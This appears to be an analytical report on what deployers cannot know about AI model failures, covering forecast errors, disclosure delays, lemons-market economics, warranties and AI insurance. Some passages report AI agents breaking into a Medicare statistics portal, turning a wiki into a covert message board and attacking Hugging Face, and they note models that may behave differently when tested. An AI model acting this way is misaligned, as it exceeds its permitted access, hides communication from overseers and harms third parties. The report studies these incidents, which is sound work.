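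How much this matters to a deployer depends on the failure. A model seems unlikely to misread a due date just because it isn't being tested. But it might well ask for approval before making a payment in a simulated office and skip that step in a real one, which would make the published rate of unauthorised payments too low. OpenAI says many of its tests avoid this problem by using real prompts. Deployers can rarely check whether a model recognised that it was being tested, because developers generally don't release its raw reasoning.

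### How much worse is public data?

To see how well an outsider could do, the researchers repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting others publish their chats. The researchers measured each error as a factor, so a forecast of either twice or half the real rate has an error of 2. The average error across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat.

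Suppose the contracts firm's true failure rate is 2%. An error of a factor of 1.75 would put the estimate at 1.1% or 3.5%, and a factor of 2.44 would put it at 0.8% or 4.9%. Both high estimates are above 3.3%, the rate at which checking every contract becomes worthwhile, so either error could lead the firm to the wrong decision. Private data therefore narrows the range quite a lot, but not enough to settle whether the firm should check every contract.

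The comparison understates OpenAI's advantage because it covers only the period before release. After release, OpenAI can grade real conversations and count the failures, while an outsider still has only a forecast. The WildChat forecasts also used OpenAI's own graders, which could read the model's reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested more models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found a similar change overall, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The firm would most like to detect this failure, because a clerk could check the dates the model was unsure of if the firm knew which they were.

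WildChat does worst on misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the conversations sampled from it contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the rest. (This is hard to square with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes those six, so they may have measured it differently.)

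For agents, OpenAI has useful records besides conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with a second model imitating the tools. At first, a judge shown a real session and an imitation side by side mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the second model could use the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of earlier tool results and read-only network access. An outsider would have none of those records.

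### The firm's traffic was not in the sample

The study left out all API and enterprise traffic, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A firm that sends contracts through the API can't assume any of these rates apply to it. The same model might invent tool results far less often when it has no tools and only four fields to fill in, or more often in a long automated task that nobody is watching.

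The second limit is that the 20 categories cover misbehaviour, and most wrong extractions aren't misbehaviour. If the model misreads "30 days from receipt" as 30 days from the invoice date, the error falls into none of the categories. The category for false statements counts a reply only when the model's reasoning indicates that it knew the statement was false.

The 20 categories together would account for at most about 1.2% of GPT-5.2's replies in real use, and that assumes no reply fell into two categories. Aigazine reported that 5.8% of the same model's replies to ordinary prompts contained a major factual error. The two tests used different prompts and graders, but it seems likely that this study did not measure most factual errors.

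The method could apply to more than misbehaviour, and OpenAI describes it as a general technique for predicting any property of a model in use. But to forecast extraction errors, a developer would need a grader that could tell a correct due date from a wrong one, and permission from customers to replay their contracts through the model.

### Incidents that took months to come out

Outsiders learn some things late because the developer was late to find them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one such case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public.

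OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency responsible, Services Australia, in an email sent at 2.42 am to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

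There were three delays: OpenAI had a record of the breach but hadn't examined it, then OpenAI knew about the breach but hadn't told the agency, and then the agency knew but hadn't told the rest of the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* later judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but also found that the government's own procedures weren't designed for such a case. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

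In mid-September OpenAI published six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it added four, involving financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. PM&C notes that Anthropic has also disclosed comparable incidents.

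OpenAI chose not to disclose at least one incident. Starting in mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German programming site that they had turned into a message board. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about this for weeks before outside researchers published the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives the company's explanation that it hadn't disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that six independent investigators then found ten more websites the agents had used in this way.

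OpenAI's reason makes some sense if disclosure is meant to warn people about a type of failure, but not if it is meant to help them estimate a failure rate, which requires a count of similar events. Two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI had refused to answer.

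The Medicare breach happened during OpenAI's own training and evaluation, so it is poor evidence of how the contracts firm's software will behave. But it shows that news of a failure can be slow to come out even when the failure harms a government. In *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), Fischer and Presta observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report. Few companies would think a series of incorrect late fees worth reporting.

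### Choosing which results to publish

Outsiders can't count the results a developer withholds, so the evidence on selective reporting comes from cases where a fuller record exists. One is OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, where the paper discloses more than the announcement. The paper reports that its main hypothesis failed. It also says that the researchers revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates, and that they later corrected a mistake that had made their method look better. OpenAI's announcement leads with the cases where rates changed a lot, describes the forecasts as pre-registered, and mentions neither the failed hypothesis nor the revision. Someone who read only the announcement would trust the method more than its inventors do, even though nothing in the announcement is false.

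A developer could also hide a lot by publishing only some of the 20 categories. GPT-5.4 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.2 in 13 of them and less often in 7, though some of the differences were tiny. OpenAI published all 20, but a developer that published only those 7 could truthfully report improvement in every category it listed, including a 61% drop in needless requests for confirmation.

Differences in openness between companies distort comparisons too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agent misbehavior, drew 24 incidents from public documents, most of them probably from real use. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 and an OpenAI blog post supplied 3. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, because they depend on what each company publishes, and a company that disclosed no incidents would have a count of zero. The catalogue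 also includes two incidents that companies shared only on condition of anonymity, so a deployer can't tell whether they involved the model it uses.

### What developers can't see

A deployer has private information besides its mix of cases. For example, the developer may not know that the deployer wants the payment due date, or that it counts a blank as a success because a clerk will fill it in. The developer may also have trouble telling a $60 error from a $50,000 one in its logs.

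The developer also doesn't see what happens after the model produces its output. It has, at most, the contract and the extracted date. The firm learns six weeks later that a supplier is chasing an unpaid invoice, and unless it tells the developer, the developer has no sign that anything went wrong. Many developers have also agreed to limits on what they may do with business customers' data, so an agreement that protects the firm's confidential documents can also stop the developer from measuring how well its model reads them. OpenAI's study leaves out API traffic partly for privacy reasons.

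Developers also don't know how people will use their models next month. In the OpenAI study, the median week-to-week change in a misbehaviour's rate under one model was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of the weekly change. PM&C concludes that developers have "the greatest visibility" of their models' behaviour, but that even they don't know the full extent of the risks.

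Failures therefore fall into four groups:

| | The deployer knows | The deployer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer knows** | Published failures, such as the filters that passed some of Fable 5's requests to an older model | How often the model invents tool results, until the developer publishes it |
| **The developer doesn't know** | Wrong due dates on the firm's amended scans, once suppliers complain | Errors that nobody has graded, and failures too rare for anyone's tests |

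A failure can move from one group to another as developers and deployers learn of it. At first, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew about the Medicare breach. OpenAI then found it in its records, and Services Australia learned of it when somebody there opened the email. With the Claude Code problems in early 2026, customers noticed them before Anthropic could reproduce them.

Explaining a failure often takes information from both companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers each keep records for investigators, including logs of the agent's actions, system documentation and details of its tools. The contracts firm can't show the developer which documents caused trouble if it keeps only the extracted dates. And if the developer has deleted the model's reasoning, it can't tell the firm whether the model missed the amendment or read it and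 ignored it.

Complaints may also undercount the bottom-right group, because they come mainly from people whom an error has hurt. A supplier will write to the firm if it is paid two weeks late, but not if it is paid two weeks early or collects the full price because the model missed a 2% discount for prompt payment. On a $50,000 invoice, the missed discount costs the firm $1,000, and neither company will find out unless somebody at the firm rereads the contract.

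## Does private knowledge let weak models drive out reliable ones?

In theory, it can. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how with the example of used cars. The owner of a car learns whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. At that price, many owners of good cars would rather keep them. The cars left on sale are worse on average, so buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

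The same could happen with models. Suppose that giving a task to a model saves a deployer $1 and each failure costs it $10. Two developers sell models for the task:

| | Reliable model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 5% |
| Value of a task to the deployer | $0.90 | $0.50 |
| Lowest price the developer will accept | $0.75 | $0.40 |

If deployers could tell the models apart, they would pay up to 90 cents for the reliable one and 50 cents for the weak one, and both developers could make a profit. If they can't, and expect half of the models on offer to be weak, they will pay no more than the average of 70 cents. The reliable model's developer needs 75 cents, so it stops selling. Once deployers realise that only the weak model is left, the price falls to 50 cents.

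Deployers then get what they pay for, since a task on the weak model is worth 50 cents to them. The loss comes from the reliable model's sales, which no longer happen. Each task on the reliable model was worth 15 cents more to deployers than the lowest price its developer would accept, compared with 10 cents for the weak model. Akerlof similarly argues that dishonest traders do harm by driving honest traders out of business, as well as by cheating customers.

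Whether the reliable model stays on sale depends on how common weak models are. If their share is λ, deployers will pay 0.90 − 0.40λ dollars a task, so the reliable model stays as long as λ is no more than 37.5%. With more than two grades, one withdrawal can cause another. For example, a third model might fail 3% of the time and be worth 70 cents a task, with a developer that needs 62 cents to keep selling it. If all three models are equally common, deployers will pay 70 cents, and the best model's developer will withdraw it. The other two are worth 60 cents on average, so the middle model's developer will withdraw it too, although it would have kept selling at 70 cents.

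In Akerlof's example, no cars are sold. Buyers value every car at one and a half times its worth to its owner, so both sides could gain from every sale. But at any price p, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them. If quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, those cars are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 0.75p to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay p.

### Does the market for models work this way?

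A deployer can try a model before committing to it, unlike Akerlof's buyers, who can't find out what they are getting until they own it. Suppose the contracts firm has a clerk check 200 extractions from each model and rejects any model with six or more errors. It would wrongly reject a model with a 1% failure rate about 1.6% of the time, and wrongly accept one with a 5% failure rate about 6% of the time.

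At $2 a check, the trial costs $400 per model, and the result is worth much more. With the reliable model, the firm can stop checking every contract and save $28,000 a month after the cost of the errors.

A trial like this is much less useful for rare failures. If a model sends $50,000 to the wrong place twice in 20,000 contracts, the firm has only a 2% chance of seeing this error in a sample of 200. A developer that had made such errors ten times rarer couldn't prove it with a short trial, and would struggle to charge extra for it. Akerlof's argument therefore seems more likely to apply to rare, expensive failures than to ordinary ones.

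He also assumes that buyer and seller meet once, whereas an API customer buys again every month. In Klein and Leffler's (1981) model, sellers keep quality high because they want the profits from future sales. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) builds on that model. Suppose the reliable developer charges 90 cents a task and secretly switches its customers to the weak model. Its profit rises from 15 to 50 cents a task until they notice and leave. If they notice after a month, the switch is profitable only if they would otherwise have stayed for less than about 3.3 months. If they take a year to notice, that threshold rises to 40 months.

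Repeat business therefore protects customers only from errors that they notice, which may not include missed discounts.

Akerlof's car owners each have one car to sell and no reputation to lose, whereas three developers supply the models behind most deployments. Akerlof lists brand names among the remedies for the problem he describes, because a disappointed customer can punish the seller by buying less in future. A developer that puts its name on a dozen models risks the sales of all of them when one turns out badly. But with only three large developers, a disappointed customer has few alternatives.

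Public rankings help too, since deployers can pay more for a better model even if they don't know its exact failure rate. They help less if developers improve only what the rankings measure. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a research review, describes how report cards could encourage health insurers to improve preventive care, which affects most customers, and spend little on cancer care. A ranking based on science questions and programming tasks could likewise give developers little reason to improve how their models handle late fees. The review also discusses a theoretical model in which every rating agency is unbiased but sellers shop around and publish their best rating, so the published ratings are too high.

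Deployers pay about forty times as much for Fable 5 as for the cheap services that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, which suggests they can tell strong models from weak ones. But part of what they pay for is easy to see, such as the ability to finish a long programming task. Two models at the same price could still differ in how often they get a due date wrong.

A developer's list price also usually stays the same whatever the customer does with the model. If a failure costs $10, the reliable model is worth 40 cents more per task than the weak one, but if a failure costs one cent, it is worth only 0.04 cents more. The reliable model's developer can survive by selling to customers for whom failures are expensive, who also have the most reason to run a trial. But it can't easily charge each of them what reliability is worth to them, so it has less reason to invest in making the model more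 reliable.

The last difference is that low prices push sellers of good cars out of the market sooner than developers of reliable models. The owner of a good car can keep driving it instead of selling it, but a developer has already paid to train its model by the time it goes on sale. If running the model costs 30 cents, the developer will keep selling at 70 cents, even if it would have to charge 75 cents to recover the training costs. Low prices would do their damage later, when the developer decided how much to spend on making its next model reliable.

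### When silence counts as bad news

In *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, Akerlof (2001) recalls that two referees for an economics journal rejected his argument, partly because traders sort eggs into grades and sell them. Sellers of good eggs have good reason to want the grades. Similarly, the reliable developer in the example could prove its 1% failure rate and charge 90 cents.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that bad sellers would then have to disclose as well. Suppose a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number and can't lie about it. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller makes no promise, buyers conclude the box is empty. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

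Suppose AI models' failure rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and any developer can prove its own model's rate for free. Deployers expect a silent developer's model to fail 5% of the time, so every developer with a lower rate publishes it. The remaining silent developers' models average 7.5%, so developers with rates between 5% and 7.5% publish too. This continues until only a developer at 10% has nothing to gain from publishing. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) works through the same steps with paintings. Good products pull down the price of bad ones because sellers can prove quality, which Autor calls roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result, where bad products pull down the price of good ones because sellers can't prove quality.

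Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind this result, and several are doubtful for models, including the assumption that disclosure is free. The reliable developer in the example can spend at most 15 cents a task on proof, so a $1 million study of one use would pay for itself after 6.7 million tasks. That is reasonable for a use that thousands of customers share, but the contracts firm alone would take almost 28 years to process that many contracts.

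Deployers also have to believe that the developer knows its model's failure rate. Suppose half of all models are weak, and half of the developers in each group, weak and reliable, have measured their failure rates. If only developers with reliable models publish the rates they have measured, two thirds of the models without published rates are weak, and a task on one of these models is worth about 63 cents on average. A developer that knows its model is weak can get that amount by not publishing, instead of the 50 cents it would get by disclosing. It can get 63 cents only while developers that have reliable models but haven't measured their rates stay in the market. If those developers need 75 cents per task, they will either leave or measure their rates.

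This doubt is justified for many uses. A developer that publishes nothing about supplier contracts may have no error data to publish, because it rarely learns which dates the model got wrong.

Other claims are hard to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Google's promise of "zero drop in output quality" is closer to the doctor's claim. "At most 1% of payment terms wrong" seems easier to check, but the two sides could still argue about which contracts to count and whether a blank is an error.

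The biggest difficulty is that an AI model's quality varies by task, whereas Grossman's buyers all agree on which product is better. An egg's grade is the same for every customer, but one model might fail on 1% of contracts and 5% of insurance claims while another does the reverse. Each developer could then truthfully publish only its better figure. Because models have thousands of possible uses, developers normally say nothing about any given one, and a deployer that assumed the worst each time would never buy anything.

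Treating a missing error rate as bad news can mislead readers. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives no error rate for ordinary prompts, although OpenAI published such rates for the GPT-5 models. Such readers would conclude that Astra makes more factual errors than older models, but OpenAI's test on flagged conversations suggests that it makes fewer.

Some sellers keep quiet because they face no penalty for it. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants rarely disclosed their hygiene reports until regulators required them to, and that patients may go on believing their hospital is above average when it discloses nothing. Competition doesn't always help, because two rivals may both stay silent if disclosure would start a price war. A seller with a good result today may also worry about having to publish a worse one next year.

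The need for secrecy is a less convincing reason to withhold error rates. Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies can disclose the error rates of decision-making systems without giving away trade secrets or helping people cheat, and that claims about either risk can hide choices that serve the company at the public's expense.

### Paying for failures instead of describing them

A developer that can't prove its failure rate could offer to pay for failures. Suppose both developers in the example promise $10 for each failure. Deployers no longer care which model they use, so they will pay $1 a task for either. The warranty costs the reliable developer 10 cents a task on average and the weak one 50 cents, so they keep 90 cents and 50 cents, the same amounts they would get if deployers knew the failure rates.

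Deployers would learn little from a promise to make a small payment. If the developers sold at 70 cents and promised only to refund the price of a failed task, the promise would cost the weak developer 3.5 cents a task and the reliable one 0.7 cents. The weak developer could easily afford to make the same offer.

Grossman argues that buyers should be suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty. By that reasoning, buyers should be very suspicious of the standard terms for AI models. In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. It does not guarantee that content will be accurate or promise to correct defects, and it makes the customer solely responsible for checking outputs. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI had updated the agreement by December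 2025, but the site's record of OpenAI's business terms lists the same refusal to guarantee accuracy.

The promise about documentation probably doesn't help with ordinary errors. If the documentation says a feature always returns four named fields and it returns three, the firm may have a complaint, but a feature that returns all four with a wrong date in one has done what the documentation describes.

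Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also make the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit its use. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, add that customers should not rely on factual statements without checking them independently.

Both companies also limit what they owe a customer who wins a claim. OpenAI's 2025 agreement caps each side's liability at the fees from the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence, and generally excludes indirect losses, including lost profits. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* describes similar limits in Anthropic's terms. If the contracts firm pays 5 cents a contract, its fees come to $12,000 a year, which is as much as it loses in a month at a 1% failure rate.

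ConductAtlas found similar caps at 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so these terms are an industry habit and don't show that every model is bad. Grossman also assumes that the buyer can't affect how often the product fails, but deployers can. If the developer paid $60 for each wrong record, the warranty would cost it $1.26 a contract at the invented firm with fewer amended scans and $3.24 at the one with more. A warranty sold at a single price would mostly attract firms with messy contracts, much as insurance can attract people who expect to claim. A firm with the warranty would also have no financial reason to improve its scans or pay a clerk to check them.

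OpenAI does cover one kind of output problem. In its *Service terms* (2026), it promises to protect API customers against claims that an output infringes someone else's intellectual property, with exceptions such as when the customer knew or should have known about the infringement. The risk of infringement depends partly on how OpenAI trains its models, while the risk of a wrong due date depends heavily on the customer's documents.

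A company that sells finished contract software would be better able to pay for errors, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions, and could inspect a sample of the customer's contracts before setting a price. It could also limit the warranty to legible documents. Dranove and Jin note that warranties are common for cars and televisions but rare for professional services, because customers have trouble judging the work even after they receive it. Payment terms are easier to judge than most professional work, since a clerk can compare the date with the signed contract.

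### An experiment with good and bad systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose when some AI systems are unreliable. The 330 online participants had to judge whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. Each person faced 30 decisions and earned a small bonus for each correct one. They could decide themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems to decide for them.

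Good systems were right 90% of the time and weak ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were weak, and the researchers didn't tell participants how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the weak ones. Another group, with nine weak systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

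Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. The researchers' settings imply the following chances of a correct answer from an AI system:

| Weak systems out of ten | Random choice | Random choice among high labels | Decisions that participants gave to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% |

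(The last column combines the groups with and without labels.) With three weak systems, participants should have used the AI nearly every time, and with nine they should hardly have used it at all. They did use it less when more systems were weak, but the drop was much smaller than it should have been. Participants who saw only names found out after every decision whether it was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were weak barely improved.

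The accuracy labels didn't change how often people used the AI, but they helped people choose better systems. People with labels got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when three systems were weak and about 0.8 more when six were, but showed no clear gain when nine were.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the labels less well as weak systems became more common. They report that with nine weak systems, the share of bad choices was 55 percentage points too high. That figure can't be right if the standard is someone who picks at random among the systems with high labels. Three of those four systems were weak, so that person would choose a weak one 75% of the time, and nobody could do more than 25 points worse. Much of the decline probably occurred because the labels are less informative when most systems are weak.

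Most surprisingly, participants with full information could see which system was right 90% of the time but gave it only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate them. The group also had only 30 people.

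If deployers behave the same way, a reliable developer will gain less from disclosure than Grossman's argument predicts. But a firm with 20,000 contracts a month has more reason to get the decision right than someone earning ten pence per answer. The firm can also keep using a model that works, which participants in the experiment could not do because the systems were replaced with new ones after every decision.

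The experiment also had no real sellers. The price was fixed, so good systems could not be sold for more or withdrawn from the market. The experiment tested only how buyers respond to hidden quality, which is half of Akerlof's argument. The weak systems were also much worse than most commercial models. Buyers should easily spot a system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but they may take months to notice that a model fails on 5% of contracts instead of 1%.

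### What would count as evidence?

Adverse selection requires the developer to know before the sale that its model is weak, and the deployer not to know. A deployer can also end up with an unreliable model through moral hazard, as when a company sells a good model and later replaces it with a cheaper one because customers won't notice.

Often neither side knows the failure rate, and then reliable models can stay on the market. Akerlof shows that used cars still sell if owners know no more about them than buyers do. Suppose neither developer in the example knows whether its model fails on 1% or 5% of tasks, so each needs at least 57.5 cents, the average of the two original minimum prices. Deployers pay 70 cents, so both developers stay in the market, although some deployers still get a weak model.

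The remedies also differ. A developer that knows its failure rate can publish it. If a seller might cut quality later, customers need to monitor the service or change the contract. If nobody knows the failure rate on amended scans, somebody has to measure it, because under a disclosure rule developers could report only that they don't know.

To show adverse selection in the model market, researchers would need prices, sales and failure rates on the same tasks, and a record of withdrawn models. If Akerlof is right, reliable models should disappear more often, or earn a smaller premium, in uses where customers can't easily spot errors. Researchers could usefully compare contract extraction with programming, where a programmer can often run the code and see at once whether it works.

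Erlei and colleagues describe their study as the first experimental evidence on how hidden quality and disclosure affect the adoption of AI systems, and note that very little empirical work has examined how people respond to disclosure rules. Some field evidence comes from companies that run open models for customers. Many of them sell what is supposed to be the same model, so careful providers could lose business to those that cut costs by using compressed copies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that many endpoints didn't match the reference model. But they didn't track whether the faithful providers lost customers or left the market, and compressing a model after customers have signed up is a case of moral hazard.

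Publishing failure rates could provide a better test. Erlei and colleagues cite research on restaurants in which prominent hygiene grades improved practices and moved customers towards places with better grades. If a trusted tester began to publish failure rates for payment terms, reliable models should gain sales or command higher prices whether or not their developers had already known the rates. To find out whether developers had known, researchers could look at what they did before the results came out. If they had known, those with low failure rates should have been more willing to advertise their models for contracts or to pay for errors. If developers' earlier choices had no connection with the results, they probably knew no more than their customers.

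## Can insurers price the risk of a model failing?

An insurer can price a model's failures if it can estimate how often they will happen, how much they will cost and how many customers they will affect at once. For a task like reading supplier contracts, it can estimate the frequency and the usual cost by testing the customer's own system. Estimating how many customers one flaw could affect is much harder, which is a large part of why insurers set low limits or exclude AI from their policies.

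### From failure rate to premium

A premium must cover expected claims (the expected number of failures times the average payment), the insurer's expenses and profit, and a loading (an extra charge for the chance that claims are higher than expected). Suppose the contracts firm buys a policy that pays $50 of the $60 an average error costs. The firm bears the other $10, so it still has some reason to prevent errors. Expected claims are $10,000 a month at a 1% failure rate and $50,000 at 5%.

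Trout and colleagues calculate the premium by multiplying expected claims by factors for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation, which is the risk that many customers claim at once. They then divide by one minus the profit margin. If the first two factors are 1, the accumulation factor is 1.2 and the margin is 10%, a 1% failure rate with expected claims of $10,000 a month gives a monthly premium of $10,000 × 1.2 / 0.9, or about $13,300. At a 5% failure rate, the premium is about $66,700.

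A firm that knew its failure rate would have little reason to buy this policy. If errors are independent and 1% of contracts fail, covered losses will usually be between $8,600 and $11,400 a month, so the firm would be paying $13,300 to cover losses it could predict. Insurance is more useful against losses the firm can't predict, such as a failure rate well above its estimate or an error that sends $50,000 to the wrong place.

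### One price for good and bad risks

Suppose an insurer can't tell firms with a 1% failure rate from firms with a 5% rate and expects equal numbers of each. Claims average $30,000 a month per firm, so it charges $30,000, leaving aside expenses and profit. A firm that knows its rate is 1% expects only $10,000 in claims, so it doesn't buy the insurance. The insurer is left with firms that cost it $50,000 each and has to raise its price to $50,000. This is Akerlof's argument again, except that the buyers have the private information.

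The low-risk firm leaves only if it knows that it is low-risk. If neither side knows the failure rate, the firm's best estimate of its claims is also $30,000, and it may well buy insurance. The insurer's problem is instead that its estimate could be wrong for many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 such firms. If their failure rates are unrelated, there is less than a 1% chance that average claims will exceed $35,000 a month. The insurer needs $5,000 a month per firm in reserve, or $60,000 for a year, and if investors want a 10% annual return on that money, each premium rises by $500 a month. But if all the firms use the same model, and it turns out to fail on either 1% or 5% of contracts at every firm, the insurer needs $20,000 a month per firm in reserve, and each premium rises by $2,000 a month instead of $500.

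In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) report a survey of 600 people in six countries who make decisions about corporate insurance. Companies that used generative AI heavily or had already had severe failures were more interested in insurance, which the authors treat as a hint of adverse selection. However, heavy use causes adverse selection only if the insurer can't observe it or can't charge for it. An insurer can ask how much a customer uses AI and set the premium accordingly, as it would for the mileage of a delivery van.

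At the moment, the more common problem may be that neither the insurer nor the business knows the failure rate. In a Deloitte survey cited by Trout and colleagues, only one in five businesses reported having a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Many of the others probably couldn't tell an insurer their agents' failure rate even if they wanted to.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, argued in June 2026 that published benchmarks don't give insurers enough information to price this risk. Benchmarks measure performance on fixed tasks, but Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, said insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether the failures could be correlated across a portfolio. The broker wants tests that cover, among other things, how often models hallucinate and whether their decisions stay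 consistent (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*).

Gallagher Re also complains that scores now cluster near the top. Its example, reported in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores about 95% on GPQA Diamond. But harder benchmarks wouldn't solve the insurer's problem, because the two invented firms with failure rates of 2.1% and 5.4% use the same model and would get the same score on any benchmark.

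A broad benchmark is also expensive to run. Gallagher Re puts the bill for testing Claude Opus 4.6 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's mix of tests, at slightly less than $5,000. That is about twelve times the cost of having a clerk check 200 of the firm's own extractions, and the insurer would learn less about how well the model extracts payment terms.

The broker was also concerned that Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to vetted partners. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock told Global Reinsurance. That claim is too strong for a policy that covers a deployer's own errors, because a deployer with access to the model can run the insurer's test cases on it. Anthropic has also since released later versions to the public as Fable.

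Restricted access matters more to an insurer that covers cyberattacks, because the insurer has to judge what attackers could do to its customers with the model. Even so, outsiders had some evidence, because the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed comparably on the same attacks.

### Is AI insurable at all?

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. They found that the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap between insurer and customer all fail to meet the requirements of traditional insurance.

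The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, repeats this assessment in a later paper, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), but reports the result inconsistently. The paper's summary lists three criteria as failed, including average loss, and five as under strain. Its key judgements list three as failed and six as at risk, and name loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss. The summary's count matches the paper's detailed discussion, in which the ninth criterion passes. The original assessment by Jia and colleagues also supports average loss as the third failure, since they expect AI losses to become frequent enough to assess in the medium term.

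Jia and colleagues rated generative AI as a whole, and they call their ratings subjective and open to debate. CSIS illustrates the problem of average loss with cases that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's invented refund policy, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was over pirated books, and a $25 million loss on the same list came from criminals who impersonated executives with a deepfake, though CSIS attributes all the cases to systems that confidently generate false content. An insurer that covered only wrong payment terms would face a much narrower range of losses.

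Insurers lack information about the risk of a model failing, but they could start to narrow that gap by asking customers how they use AI. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which found that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data" and that insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI.

### The spread of exclusions

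Many insurers have prepared to exclude AI rather than price its risk. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that insurers can adopt. On 1 January 2026, its exclusion of generative AI took effect for general liability policies, which cover claims by other people for injury and property damage. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

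Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed one for claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose its cover because someone who sued it mentioned AI, even if AI did not cause the harm.

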